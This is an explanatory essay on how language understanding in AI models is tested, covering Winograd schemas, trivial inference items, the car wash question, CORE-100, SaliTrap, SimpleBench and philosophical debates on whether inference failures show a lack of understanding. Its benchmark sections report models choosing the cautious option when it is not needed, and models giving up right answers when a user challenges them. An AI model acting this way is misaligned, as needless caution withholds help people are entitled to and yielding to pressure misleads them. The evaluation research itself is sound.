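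The translators found that 89 of the English items, or 5%, were ambiguous or mislabeled. A model that guessed on these items and answered all the others correctly would score about 97.5%, less than 3 points above Claude Sonnet 4.5. WinoGrande can therefore measure little further improvement in the best models.

Models reached these scores sooner than some researchers expected. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, cites a 2022 estimate, based on the large language model Gopher, that such a model would need at least two quadrillion parameters to match people on WinoGrande. That is almost 5,000 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B has.

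### Schemas and ordinary pronouns

Schemas are meant to be unusually hard, so it seems natural to assume that a model that solves them can also handle the pronouns in ordinary text. Porada and Cheung (2024) tested this in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task* by comparing Llama 3.1 70B, which received 32 solved examples, with Maverick, a 2024 program trained specifically to find which expressions in a text refer to the same thing.

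For the ordinary pronouns, they used existing collections in which people had marked what each pronoun refers to. They turned these into questions with two options, the correct noun phrase and another from the same passage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on six of the tests.

| Test | Llama 3.1 70B | Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| News, conversations and web pages (OntoNotes) | 87 | 96 |
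| Other genres, such as forums and video blogs (OntoGUM) | 84 | 90 |
| English exams (PreCo) | 88 | 94 |
| Wikipedia (GAP) | 77 | 88 |
| Original schemas (WSC273) | 82 | 71 |
| WinoGrande items about people | 80 | 60 |

Llama did better on the schemas and Maverick on the ordinary text, so a ranking based on schemas alone would have been misleading.

Maverick had an advantage on OntoNotes because it had trained on other texts from that collection. A version trained on PreCo instead scored 71% on OntoNotes, well below Llama. But the main version beat Llama on OntoGUM, PreCo and GAP without having trained on any of them. An older specialised program that uses hand-written rules, however, generally did worse than language models on both kinds of test.

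Porada and Cheung looked for the reason. Gender and number often help identify what an ordinary pronoun refers to, while Winograd schemas deliberately exclude them. Llama might have been overlooking these clues, but stating the nouns' gender in the prompt raised its accuracy on one collection from 86% to only 87%, and stating their number did not help.

Another possibility is that schemas suit language models. Replacing "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase" gives two sentences, and the more probable one contains the answer. Language models learn to estimate such probabilities. In ordinary text, the noun phrase a pronoun refers to is not always its most probable replacement. The researchers did not test this explanation. They expect larger models to do better, so Llama's 2024 results may not hold for current models.

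Porada argues that two tests of the same ability should rank systems in a similar order. Tests of pronouns and other referring expressions often rank them differently, partly because their makers disagree about what counts as referring to the same thing.

The thesis also tests whether models can judge how plausible an event is, an ability that schemas are supposed to require. In experiments first published in 2021, RoBERTa and related models rated plausibility inconsistently when a general word replaced a specific one. For example, a model might rate "a person breathing" as very plausible but "a dentist breathing" as implausible. The mistake resembles an error in monotonicity inference, since every dentist is a person. RoBERTa had scored 90% on the schemas in 2019, so a model of this kind could do well on them without judging plausibility reliably.

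### The two designs side by side

The table compares the original schemas with the test set of Basmov and colleagues.

| | Trivial inferences | Winograd schemas |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the world | Hardly any | Needed, at least by people |
| Grammar and word meaning | Usually settle the answer | Leave two possible answers |
| Arrangement of items | Single-label groups | Twins with opposite answers |
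| Score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Score from always giving the same answer | 0% or 100% on each group | 50% |
| Random guessing, with both items of a pair required | 11% | 25% |
| Cost of new items | Low, since one sentence yields dozens | High, at about three schemas an hour |
| Leaks into training text | Not measured, but new items are cheap | Common, and replacements are costly |

The 11% figure is for scoring each plain item and its "I hope" version as a pair. This would give the trivial inferences the main advantage of twins, because a model that always answered "true" would score zero.

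Trivial items are easy to write, but many of them reuse the same sentence. Most Winograd schemas describe a new situation, so each one adds more independent evidence, although there are fewer of them.

Winograd schemas can reveal gaps in knowledge that trivial inferences miss. A program could correctly infer "someone" from "her brother" every time without knowing that large objects do not fit into small containers. But when a model gets the trophy sentence wrong, we can't tell whether it lacks this knowledge or has misunderstood "too" or "because". A model that fails to infer "Someone was singing" is not missing any facts about the world, although it may have misunderstood the three labels.

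Trivial inferences test whether a model notices that a speaker has not asserted something. In "I suspect that the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", "it" still means the trophy. A model that ignored "I suspect that" could still answer the schema question correctly, but it would wrongly conclude that the trophy doesn't fit. Asking both what "it" refers to and whether the trophy fits would test the two abilities on the same sentence.

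## How do everyday commonsense questions compare?

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away ..." All four recommended walking. The better answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

Like the trivial inferences, this question requires no special knowledge, but the answer does not follow from its words alone. If the first two sentences are the premise and "The speaker has to drive to the car wash" is the hypothesis, the correct label under the strict definition of entailment is neutral, because the car may already be at the car wash or the speaker may want to check the queue first. "Drive" is still the better answer because people who ask this usually have the car with them and want to wash it on this trip.

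A model that answers "walk" may therefore have overlooked the car or assumed a different situation. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, which makes sense only if the car is already there. That is an odd assumption, since someone who can choose to drive presumably has the car with them. But whenever "Her brother was singing" is true, "Someone was singing" is also true, whatever the situation.

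### 53 models and 10,000 people

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) asked the models the question for Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On a single try, 11 models chose "drive". Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times.

| Times the model chose "drive" | Number of models |
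|---|---|
| 10 out of 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 out of 10 | 3 |
| 1 to 6 out of 10 | 12 |
| 0 out of 10 | 33 |

The five models with perfect scores were Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Ten tries are too few to show that a model is reliable, since one that chooses "drive" 90% of the time would still get a perfect score in about a third of such tests.

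Some correct answers were based on bad reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing food to replace them causes pollution. On the ten later tries, it made the same argument but recommended walking every time.

Many people online had objected that humans would get the question wrong too, so Wunderlich had the company Rapidata put it to 10,000 people, who saw only the question and two buttons. Of them, 71.5% chose "drive". Seven models did better, and GPT-5, with seven out of ten, did about the same.

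Careless clicking may explain some of the human errors. It would explain all of them only if 57% of participants had chosen at random, since half of random choices would be correct. Other participants may have made the same mistake as the models, or imagined a situation in which walking makes sense.

The pronoun items in the 2023 test set were far easier for people, with a majority of three annotators right on every item checked. A majority of three randomly chosen Rapidata participants would choose "drive" only about 80% of the time. The comparison favours the pronoun items somewhat, because their annotators were hand-picked. Still, more than a quarter of people can get a question wrong even when it seems trivial to its writer, so a test's makers have to measure how easy it is.

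### Varying the distance

A single answer shows which option a model prefers but not what the preference depends on. Li, Zhang and colleagues (*The Model Says Walk*, 2026) varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They also asked the same question about a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near and driving if it is far.

They tested seven open models, whose probabilities anyone can read. After each question they added the word "Final:" and compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

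*s* = log P("walk") − log P("drive")

A score above zero means that the model gives "walk" a higher probability than "drive". At a score of 2.4, "walk" is about 11 times as probable as "drive", and at −2.1, "drive" is about 8 times as probable as "walk".

If a model's answer depended on the fact that the car has to be there, *s* would stay below zero at every distance to the car wash, and the curve would be flat. But in all seven models, the car wash curve fell with distance much as the coffee shop curve did, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. The car wash curve was lower by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. The table gives the results for four of the models.

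| Model | *s* at 10 m, coffee shop | *s* at 10 m, car wash | Shortest distance with "drive", coffee shop | Shortest distance with "drive", car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.1 | 2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

The goal of washing a car made "drive" more probable, but in six of the seven models it did not outweigh the effect of a short distance.

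GPT-OSS-120B preferred "drive" for the car wash at every distance, so it would have seemed to understand the problem in a test with only that question. But it barely preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift towards driving was enough to produce the right answer. Its preference for driving to the car wash also grew with distance, although distance should not matter there.

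This is much better evidence than a single question, because the coffee shop question shows how a model answers when the car is irrelevant. However, Li and colleagues did not draw the same curve for people. The average for people might also change with distance, since 28.5% of Rapidata's participants chose "walk" at 50 metres and probably fewer would at 5 kilometres.

The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning, which can change the result. GPT-OSS-120B preferred "drive" in all six of Li and colleagues' wordings of the car wash question, but chose it only once in ten tries in Wunderlich's test, where it wrote an answer.

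### Removing the reason to drive

Li and colleagues also built CORE-100, a set of 100 minimal pairs that models answer in writing. In one version of each scenario, an unstated fact rules out the tempting option. The other version changes a few words so that this option becomes the better one. In one pair, a couch is too heavy to carry, but changing "couch" to "lamp" removes that problem.

Five people judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios. A scenario was included only if at least four agreed on the answer to each version. It also had to meet standards for the raters' confidence and for natural wording, and two other people had to confirm that only the intended fact differed between the versions. Fifteen candidates failed even after a rewrite.

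Let *a* be the share of trials in which a model chooses the cautious option, such as driving, when it is needed, and *r* the share when it is not needed. The difference *a* − *r* is like the earlier comparison of "true" answers after "We are happy that" and "I hope", so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. The table gives percentages for four of the ten models tested in July 2026.

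| | Cautious option when needed | Cautious option when not needed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 | 41 |
| Human raters | 96 | 10 | 87 |

All ten models chose the cautious option too often in scenarios that didn't require it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the scenarios that required caution but came fourth when both versions counted. The human scores are somewhat too high because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to select the scenarios.

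In sixteen of the scenarios, as in the car wash question, an object has to be at the destination. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose correctly in these scenarios, while GPT-5.4 did so in 47% of trials and Llama 4 Scout in 28%. In one scenario, the choice is whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, and the ten models chose "drive" 46% of the time on average. So by mid-2026, some widely used models had solved this type of problem, but others had not.

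### Can a better prompt fix the error?

The wording of the instructions can change a model's answer completely. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a car wash 100 metres away, 20 times with each of six sets of instructions.

| Instructions | Chose "drive" (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 |
| Adviser, with facts about the user and the parked car | 30 |
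| Adviser, with the STAR method | 85 |
| Adviser, with the STAR method and the facts | 95 |
| All of these, with further background | 100 |

The STAR method, which people use to prepare for job interviews, has four steps: situation, task, action and result. It gave Claude no new information but required it to state the task before answering. In the trials with the adviser and STAR alone, Claude described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes and as getting the person there in the three failures.

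With only 20 trials, the true rate behind the 85% could plausibly be anything from about 62% to 97%. Jo also makes InterviewMate, an interview coaching program that uses the STAR method, so had a reason to hope the method worked.

But Jo's next study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), reports worse results for the product. With the short STAR prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose "drive" in all of 100 trials. When the same method was one part of InterviewMate's instructions, which run to more than 60 lines, the model chose "drive" in 0% or 30% of trials, depending on the user profile. The longer instructions also told the model to lead with specifics. In one response, Claude recommended walking before it worked through the four steps, where it correctly noted that the car had to be there.

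Jo never asked about a trip for which walking was right, so these experiments cannot show whether the STAR method made Claude take the car into account or only made it more inclined to say "drive". Li and colleagues checked for this on four models with three other prompts, which told the model to list the conditions for reaching the goal, break the goal into steps, or think step by step. Only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and model gave a statistically reliable improvement on the pairs, of 4 percentage points. Li and colleagues did not test STAR or Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Jo's result may still reflect a real improvement.

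### Distracting numbers

Wunderlich and Jo both noticed that wrong answers tended to focus on the short distance. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026), Wu, Xue and colleagues built SaliTrap, a larger test based on such distractions. It contains 1,145 requests for a plan or a calculation that include plenty of numbers but rest on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. To pass, a model has to identify the problem and decline the task.

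Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the twelve models, with 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%. The models did worse on requests with more numbers. Li and colleagues found a similar effect when they wrote 19 scenarios in three versions each. Average accuracy rose from 70% with the strongest distraction to 84% with the weakest.

The low scores are weak evidence of how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept rewriting the requests until a strong model failed, and selected the ones it failed. They also collected no human answers, so we don't know how many people would start calculating too.

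Wu and colleagues' most useful result concerns responses in which a model noted the problem and then did the task anyway. When the researchers asked four models about the underlying fact without the task, the models answered correctly in more than 90% of these cases. They evidently had the knowledge but did not act on it. GLM-5.1 was especially prone to this. The researchers report that it complied 86% of the time after noticing a problem, but that figure excludes cases in which it noticed and declined. With those cases included, it complied about 56% of the time.

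Telling a model to first check whether a task was feasible raised its score considerably. But every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so a prompt that made a model more likely to reject any request would also raise its score.

### Alice's brothers and sisters

In another well-known puzzle, Alice has brothers and sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has *M* sisters, the answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is also her brother's sister. As with the car question, the answer depends on a fact that the question does not mention. A reader also has to assume that all the children have the same parents, since a half-brother might have other sisters.

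*Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026) tests models on variations of this problem that keep its structure and difficulty the same. For example, the numbers of brothers and sisters can change, but the solution is still to add one. Someone who understands the problem should therefore do about equally well on every version.

The accuracy of most leading models varied widely between versions of the problem, and many models fell close to zero. The models often defended wrong answers with confident explanations. Reasoning models such as o1-mini and DeepSeek R1 did clearly better, but their accuracy still varied widely. Nezhurina et al. also gave the models control problems of a similar form, and the results ruled out basic trouble with reading the sentences or numbers as the cause.

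A different assumption about the family cannot easily explain these swings, because changing the numbers gives a model no reason to drop that assumption. Testing variations therefore leaves less doubt than asking a single commonsense question. The models named here date from 2024 and January 2025, so the swings may be smaller or absent in later models.

### SimpleBench

SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, including trick questions. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports that nine people averaged 83.7%. Despite the title, people no longer outscore frontier models on the test.

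| Date | Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 81.9 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 83.6 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 86.5 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6 |

The June score comes from a newsletter by Doroshenko, and the September scores come from a copy of the leaderboard that the browser company Tabbit describes in *SimpleBench* (2026). By September the best models had overtaken the human average, though not by a clear margin. Claude Fable 5.1 was 2.9 points ahead, but the human average has a standard error of at least 2.5 points because it is based on 225 answers, 25 from each of the nine people.

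People averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, so they got about one question in six wrong. Its questions are easy in the sense that they need no specialist knowledge, but a wrong answer to one is much less surprising than a failure to infer "someone" from "her brother".

Newer models still make occasional mistakes on even simpler tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 elementary questions, some with pictures, such as how many mugs have no steam rising from them. In November 2026, the top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and when these models had to answer all four correctly on repeated runs, their average fell to 85.8%.

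A model that answers 97% of questions correctly and makes unrelated errors will get four questions right on all four runs of each only about 61% of the time. The top models did much better, so their errors must have been concentrated in certain groups. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, a problem that neither the car wash question nor the trivial inferences would reveal.

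### When a question becomes famous

The car wash question spread so widely that it may no longer test what it did in February 2026. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the researcher Marina Danilevsky says the question no longer works because models have learned it from Reddit. She says the same of a riddle about a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom, where the answer is that the cup is upside down.

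Danilevsky offers no measurements, and a newer model may also succeed because it reasons better. A correct answer to the famous question cannot distinguish between these explanations. Winograd schemas lost some of their value in the same way, but there were at least a few hundred of them. A one-question test can become useless as soon as its answer appears in the training text.

Researchers can still use the car wash question if they change the reason for the trip. Li and colleagues suggest asking whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that has only memorised the answer to the original question will recommend driving.

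## Does passing or failing show anything about understanding?

A low score on a trivial inference test does not by itself show that a model fails to understand English. That conclusion needs an argument:

1. Whoever understands a sentence accepts its trivial consequences.
2. The model does not accept that "Someone was singing" follows from "Her brother was singing".
3. Therefore the model does not understand "Her brother was singing".

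If both premises are true, so is the conclusion. Basmov and colleagues made the weaker claim that errors on such items are strong evidence against human-like understanding. That claim can be true even if premise 1 has a few exceptions.

Premise 1 also covers only some of the errors. If a model is given "I hope that her brother was singing" and answers "true" to the claim that he was, it has accepted something that does not follow. To count this against the model, we need a second premise, that anyone who understands a sentence does not take it to imply what it plainly leaves open.

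### Is inference part of understanding?

Inferentialists hold that the meaning of a word consists at least partly in the inferences it allows. Cooper and colleagues relied on a similar view when they built the FraCaS suite. The view is especially plausible for "someone", because a child can't learn that word by having examples pointed out, as they can with "brother". One of the two proof rules for the symbol ∃ that the logician Gerhard Gentzen published in the 1930s allows the step from S(*b*) to ∃*x* S(*x*), which is the step the pronoun items test. An inferentialist can therefore say that a person who never accepts this step has not learned what "someone" means.

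In *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?* (2010), Wikforss recalls an older example from the philosophers Paul Grice and Peter Strawson that supports the same view. If a man says that his neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, we don't believe him, but the child could prove us wrong by explaining the theory. If he says that the three-year-old is an adult, and means it literally, we conclude that he doesn't know what one of his words means.

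Slurs are a harder case, and McCullagh's *How to Use a Concept You Reject* (2011) discusses one of them, "Boche", an old slur for Germans. People who use the word infer that if someone is German, he is a Boche, and that if he is a Boche, he is cruel. Some inferentialists hold that having the concept requires accepting both inferences. The philosopher Timothy Williamson objected that he accepts neither and still knows what the word means, which is why he finds it offensive.

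McCullagh accepts this objection but thinks inferentialists can accommodate it. Using a word to describe the world and using it to report what others say or think are different abilities, and Williamson needs only the second to understand a racist. The same distinction could apply to a language model. It might correctly explain what people mean by "someone" and still fail to draw the inference, so researchers should test both abilities.

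### Peter and Stephen

Williamson's more general objection, from *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), concerns a sentence that seems impossible to doubt, "Every vixen is a vixen". Peter, an invented character, understands "Every F is a G" as

∃*x* F(*x*) ∧ ∀*x* (F(*x*) → G(*x*))

The first half is that there is at least one F. Standard logic uses only the second half, which is true if there are no Fs. Peter has also come to believe, through the internet, that there are no vixens, so he doubts that every vixen is a vixen.

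Stephen, another invented character, thinks that "vixen" is a vague word and that sentences with vague words can be neither true nor false, so he does not accept the sentence either. Both men otherwise talk about foxes as everyone else does. According to Williamson, they have odd views about logic but understand the sentence.

Williamson adds the real example of the logician Vann McGee, who argued in 1985 against modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer *q* from *p* and "if *p*, then *q*". McGee's best-known case concerns the American election of 1980, in which Ronald Reagan was far ahead of the other Republican, John Anderson. It was reasonable to believe that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan, it would be Anderson, and also that a Republican would win. But it was not reasonable to conclude that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, because the Democrat, Jimmy Carter, was much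 more likely to. Whether or not McGee was right, nobody thinks he failed to understand the word "if".

Logicians who support free logic, which allows names that refer to nothing, reject the general inference from a name to "something", or from S(*b*) to ∃*x* S(*x*). In some versions of free logic, "Pegasus is Pegasus" is true although nothing is Pegasus. These logicians would still accept that someone was singing if her brother was, since only people who exist can sing.

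Williamson explains such cases by how a person's beliefs are connected. He argues that normal judgements on many other points can make up for unusual ones on a single point, so no single sentence is a decisive test of understanding. If he is right, premise 1 is false as stated.

### Replies to Williamson

Wikforss agrees that no single sentence can serve as a test of understanding, but denies that understanding can be entirely independent of belief. Williamson gives Peter and Stephen theories that make sense of their doubts, and Wikforss argues that we would not regard them as competent without those theories. An example would be a speaker who questions "Every vixen is a female fox" and all related inferences without ever offering a reason. Williamson replies that a background theory only makes communication easier and that a speaker could understand without one, which Wikforss finds hard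 to believe.

An example from the philosopher Tyler Burge shows how Wikforss's standard works. A man says that he drinks orangutans for breakfast. If a quack has cheated him by selling him "orangutan juice", he has a false belief about what he drinks. If nothing like that has happened, he probably means orange juice. We have to look at much of what he says to tell which.

Rattan and Wikforss, in *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?*, describe another way to keep a link between understanding and acceptance. A patient who complains of arthritis in his thigh has the concept of arthritis but understands it incompletely, because arthritis affects only joints. Perhaps only full understanding requires accepting certain sentences. Williamson denies that McGee's understanding is partial, since McGee is as expert as anyone. Partial understanding is a more natural description of a language model that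 uses a word well in most places and badly in a few.

Boghossian (2020), in *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, ties understanding to a disposition to accept an inference rather than to actual acceptance. An expert may be disposed to accept an inference but hold back for theoretical reasons, just as a prisoner in handcuffs may still be disposed to hit out. Williamson answers that the expert could eventually lose the disposition too. Boghossian's criterion is whether the inference still seems compelling to her when she considers it on its own. Suppose that, even with her theory set aside, she no longer finds it at all plausible to infer "Mary ate the apple" from "Mary ate the apple and the pear". Boghossian doubts that she still means by "and" what we do. No one has described a child who clearly understands "and" but learned it without ever finding this inference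 plausible.

The philosopher Paolo Casalegno imagined a woman who cannot make inferences at all but can still look at a scene and correctly report, "The box is red and the book is blue." Casalegno thinks she knows what "and" means. Boghossian replies that she may not have full mastery of it, and that it is unclear how describing scenes would show a grasp of "if". But he also allows that there may be more than one way to master a concept. A language model that uses "someone" correctly in a story but fails the inference test resembles Casalegno's character.

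Warren (2021), in *Defending understanding-assent links*, also rejects Williamson's conclusion, and thinks that links between understanding and accepting particular sentences or inferences can be defended without Wikforss's appeal to a person's beliefs as a whole. Warren distinguishes different kinds of logical deviance, including a revolutionary kind. This is useful because someone who wants to change the rules for "every" is not a clear counterexample to a claim about what the word requires now. Williamson had also warned that making acceptance of certain sentences part of understanding would be dogmatic, since a later thinker may find good reasons to doubt them. Warren denies that the links lead to such dogmatism.

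Premise 1 still holds after these replies as a rule with exceptions. A person who understands a sentence will normally accept its trivial consequences, and a refusal needs to be explained.

### Do models err as philosophers do?

Peter's theory predicts that he will also doubt "Every unicorn is a unicorn" and accept "Every dog is a dog". The errors of the 2023 models were less systematic. Text-davinci-003 accepted many more of the pronoun pairs when the premise began with a phrase such as "We are happy that". It is hard to imagine a theory of "someone" that would explain this, because if a person's brother sang, then someone sang, whether or not anyone is happy about it.

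Some errors could still come from a consistent but unusual standard, such as accepting whatever is "most likely true" or demanding that an inference yield something new. With either standard, the model would disagree with the test's makers about the task rather than about what the sentences mean. But this explanation has to fit the model's other answers. For example, a model that demands something new should reject obvious consequences everywhere, including after "We are happy that". A model can produce a fluent reason for almost any answer, so the reason alone is not the background story that Wikforss asks for.

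Her standard also requires looking at how models use a word outside the test. The models of 2023 could write whole stories that used "someone" correctly. This counts in their favour, so a model that failed the pronoun items is better described as partly understanding the word than as not understanding it at all, unless the test itself caused the errors.

### Is a wrong answer only a slip?

Premise 2 assumes that a model's answer shows what the model accepts. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence (what speakers know of their language) from performance (what they do with it on a given occasion). Most people get lost in "The cheese the rat the cat chased ate was old" because their memory fails them. They have the competence to understand it, since with a pencil they can work out that the cat chased the rat and the rat ate the cheese.

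Wikforss points out that Williamson does not claim that Peter is secretly inclined to accept the sentence and makes a mistake. Someone who defends a model by calling its errors slips does make that kind of claim, and needs independent evidence for it, because otherwise the same defence would excuse any error.

If a model gives the right answer on most repeated runs, an occasional wrong one looks like a slip. The later version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "true" after "I hope" and similar phrases, so its errors were far too regular to be slips. They could still come from a fixed preference for one answer, which, like a slip, is a fault in performance rather than understanding. A researcher can check by removing the suspected obstacle, for example by measuring the model's probabilities instead of asking for a label.

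A researcher can also ask the model to recheck its answer, since people who have slipped usually correct themselves. But a model may give up a right answer when a user challenges it, so the researcher has to challenge both right and wrong answers. The results support the idea that the errors were slips only if the model corrects wrong answers much more often than it abandons right ones.

A model can fail a test because it lacks an ability the test was not meant to measure. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a dispute over tests of whether models can track other people's beliefs. In one test, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and the model has to say what a person who sees the bag believes is inside. The psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often failed such altered versions,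 and Ullman concluded that models probably do not track beliefs. Later researchers found that many of these errors disappeared when the text stated that people can see what is inside a transparent bag, a fact the models had been missing.

Trivial inferences require hardly any facts of this kind, so a failure on them has fewer explanations besides a lack of understanding. The main one left is that the model may have misused the three labels.

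Keller and Eisenmann also report evidence from inside a model. When a model reads a sentence, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, **h**. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to read some piece of information from this list. It calculates

**w** · **h** + *b*

and answers "true" if the result is positive and "false" otherwise. Researchers choose the weights **w** and the constant *b* using sentences whose truth they know, then try the formula on new ones. In a 2024 experiment, a more elaborate version of this method distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using the twelfth layer of the small model Llama 3 8B. Keller and Eisenmann conclude that a model sometimes gives a wrong answer even though earlier layers have registered the truth.

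This shows that such slips are possible, but not that the errors on pronoun items were slips. The experiment was about whether single statements are true, while an inference test is about whether one sentence follows from another. A probe may also find information that the model never uses. A closer test would be to train a probe to separate entailed from neutral hypotheses, try it on pairs that the model gets wrong, and then change the relevant numbers inside the model to see whether its answer changes.

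Keller and Eisenmann object more broadly to arguments from failure. They argue that abilities come in degrees, so failing a particular task does not show that the ability is absent. This is a good reason to reject the unqualified conclusion in step 3. But it also means that anyone who claims the model understands language should say how much it understands and which failures would lower that estimate.

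### How much should one error count?

With both premises weakened, the argument becomes a matter of probability. Let U mean that a model understands the sentence and F that it fails the item. By Bayes' rule,

P(U | F) / P(¬U | F) = [P(U) / P(¬U)] × [P(F | U) / P(F | ¬U)]

Suppose a model is equally likely to understand or not, and a model that doesn't understand picks one of the three labels at random, so it fails two thirds of the time. The annotators in the 2023 study gave the wrong label about 4% of the time. If models that understand also fail about 4% of the time, one error multiplies the odds of understanding by 0.04 / 0.67 = 0.06, and the probability of understanding drops from 50% to about 6%. If the labels confuse models so much that those that understand fail 40% of the time (an invented figure), one error multiplies the odds by 0.6, and the probability drops only to about 38%.

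More errors of the same kind do not necessarily strengthen the evidence that a model lacks understanding. If a confusing label caused the first error, it probably caused the next fifty too, so a researcher learns more by removing the label than by adding items.

### The argument from success

A parallel argument concludes that a model understands the sentences because it gets the test items right. Its weak point is the assumption that only something that understands the sentences would get the items right.

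*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review that draws on philosophy, cognitive science and AI research, illustrates the problem with two programs that predict how far an object falls. One looks up the answer in a table of past measurements. The other calculates

*d* = ½*gt*²

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. The formula ignores air resistance, so the table can win on a test that uses its own entries, by 83% to 76% in the example. Yet many people would say that the program with the formula has the better grasp of falling objects. Its advantage shows when the test asks about a time that is not in the table.

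A lookup table with 17,300 entries would get every item in Basmov and colleagues' set right. A much smaller program that never reads the hypothesis would also do well. It would answer "neutral" if the premise begins with one of the 23 non-factives or contains one of the nine adverbs, and "true" otherwise. It should be right, with few or no exceptions, on nine of the eleven groups. It would fail only on the monotonicity pairs whose hypothesis does not follow from the plain premise, when that premise appears plain or after a presupposition trigger. Its average would be about 82%, compared with 71% for the best model in 2023.

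This program shows why consistent answers across changed contexts are worth more than a high score on one group, and also why two contexts are not enough. A program that always answers "true" fails as soon as "I hope" appears. The program with the list handles "I hope" but fails on further changes:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct answer | Program with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her brother was singing. | Someone was singing. | entailment | entailment |
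| I hope her brother was singing. | Someone was singing. | neutral | neutral |
| Her brother was singing, probably because he was happy. | Someone was singing. | entailment | neutral |
| Her brother was singing. | Her sister was singing. | neutral | entailment |

In the third row, "probably" applies to the reason, not the singing. Each new context rules out some way of answering correctly without using the whole sentence. Random guessing among three labels would get all four rows right about once in 81 attempts, but guessing is a smaller concern than rules that work in nearly all other cases. The rows are useful because those rules fail on them.

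Even so, a longer list of rules could cover all four rows. The more contexts the rules cover, the harder it is to say how having them would differ from knowing how the words work.

### Can text alone give meaning?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that no amount of success at predicting text could amount to understanding. They treated meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers want to convey with them:

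M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define understanding an expression as recovering the communicative intent behind it, which is usually about something outside language. They argued that a system that learns only from text cannot learn the relation between expressions and intents, because text contains only the expressions.

Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and eventually answers in place of one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other person is facing an angry bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it cannot help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with the things they refer to.

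In 2022 Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defended the opposite view, arguing that much of meaning lies in conceptual role, the way a concept relates to other concepts. For example, a debt is not an object you can look at, and knowing what a debt is consists largely in knowing how it relates to lending, owing and repaying. Because text is full of such relations, they thought that language models probably capture important parts of meaning, even without contact with the things that words refer to. Piantadosi (2024) developed a related account of human concepts, in which lists of numbers like those inside a language model represent concepts and the relations among them.

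A pass on the pronoun items would not show which of these views is right. Someone who reads "The florp was grelling" can infer that something was grelling without knowing what a florp is or what grelling involves. The inference depends on how the expressions relate to one another, which the octopus could learn. Merrill and colleagues proved a similar result, that the texts of ideal speakers reveal which sentences entail which. Bender and Koller could accept all this and still reply that knowing what follows from a sentence differs from knowing what it is about.

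Piantadosi and Hill could not rely on a pass alone to show understanding either. On their view, meaning depends on how a system's internal states relate to each other, and the program with 32 expressions has almost no relevant internal states. A researcher would have to examine the model's internal states as well as its answers.

Bender and Koller's argument also applies less directly to chatbots than to systems trained only on text. The models of 2023 had further training to follow instructions, and many current ones also process pictures. A test made only of sentence pairs cannot settle the separate dispute over whether these additions supply the connection that Bender and Koller say is missing.

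### Four kinds of requirement

Chen and colleagues trace many disputes about machine understanding to different ideas of what understanding is. They distinguish two basic accounts and two further requirements that either account may include. The last column applies their distinctions to the pronoun test.

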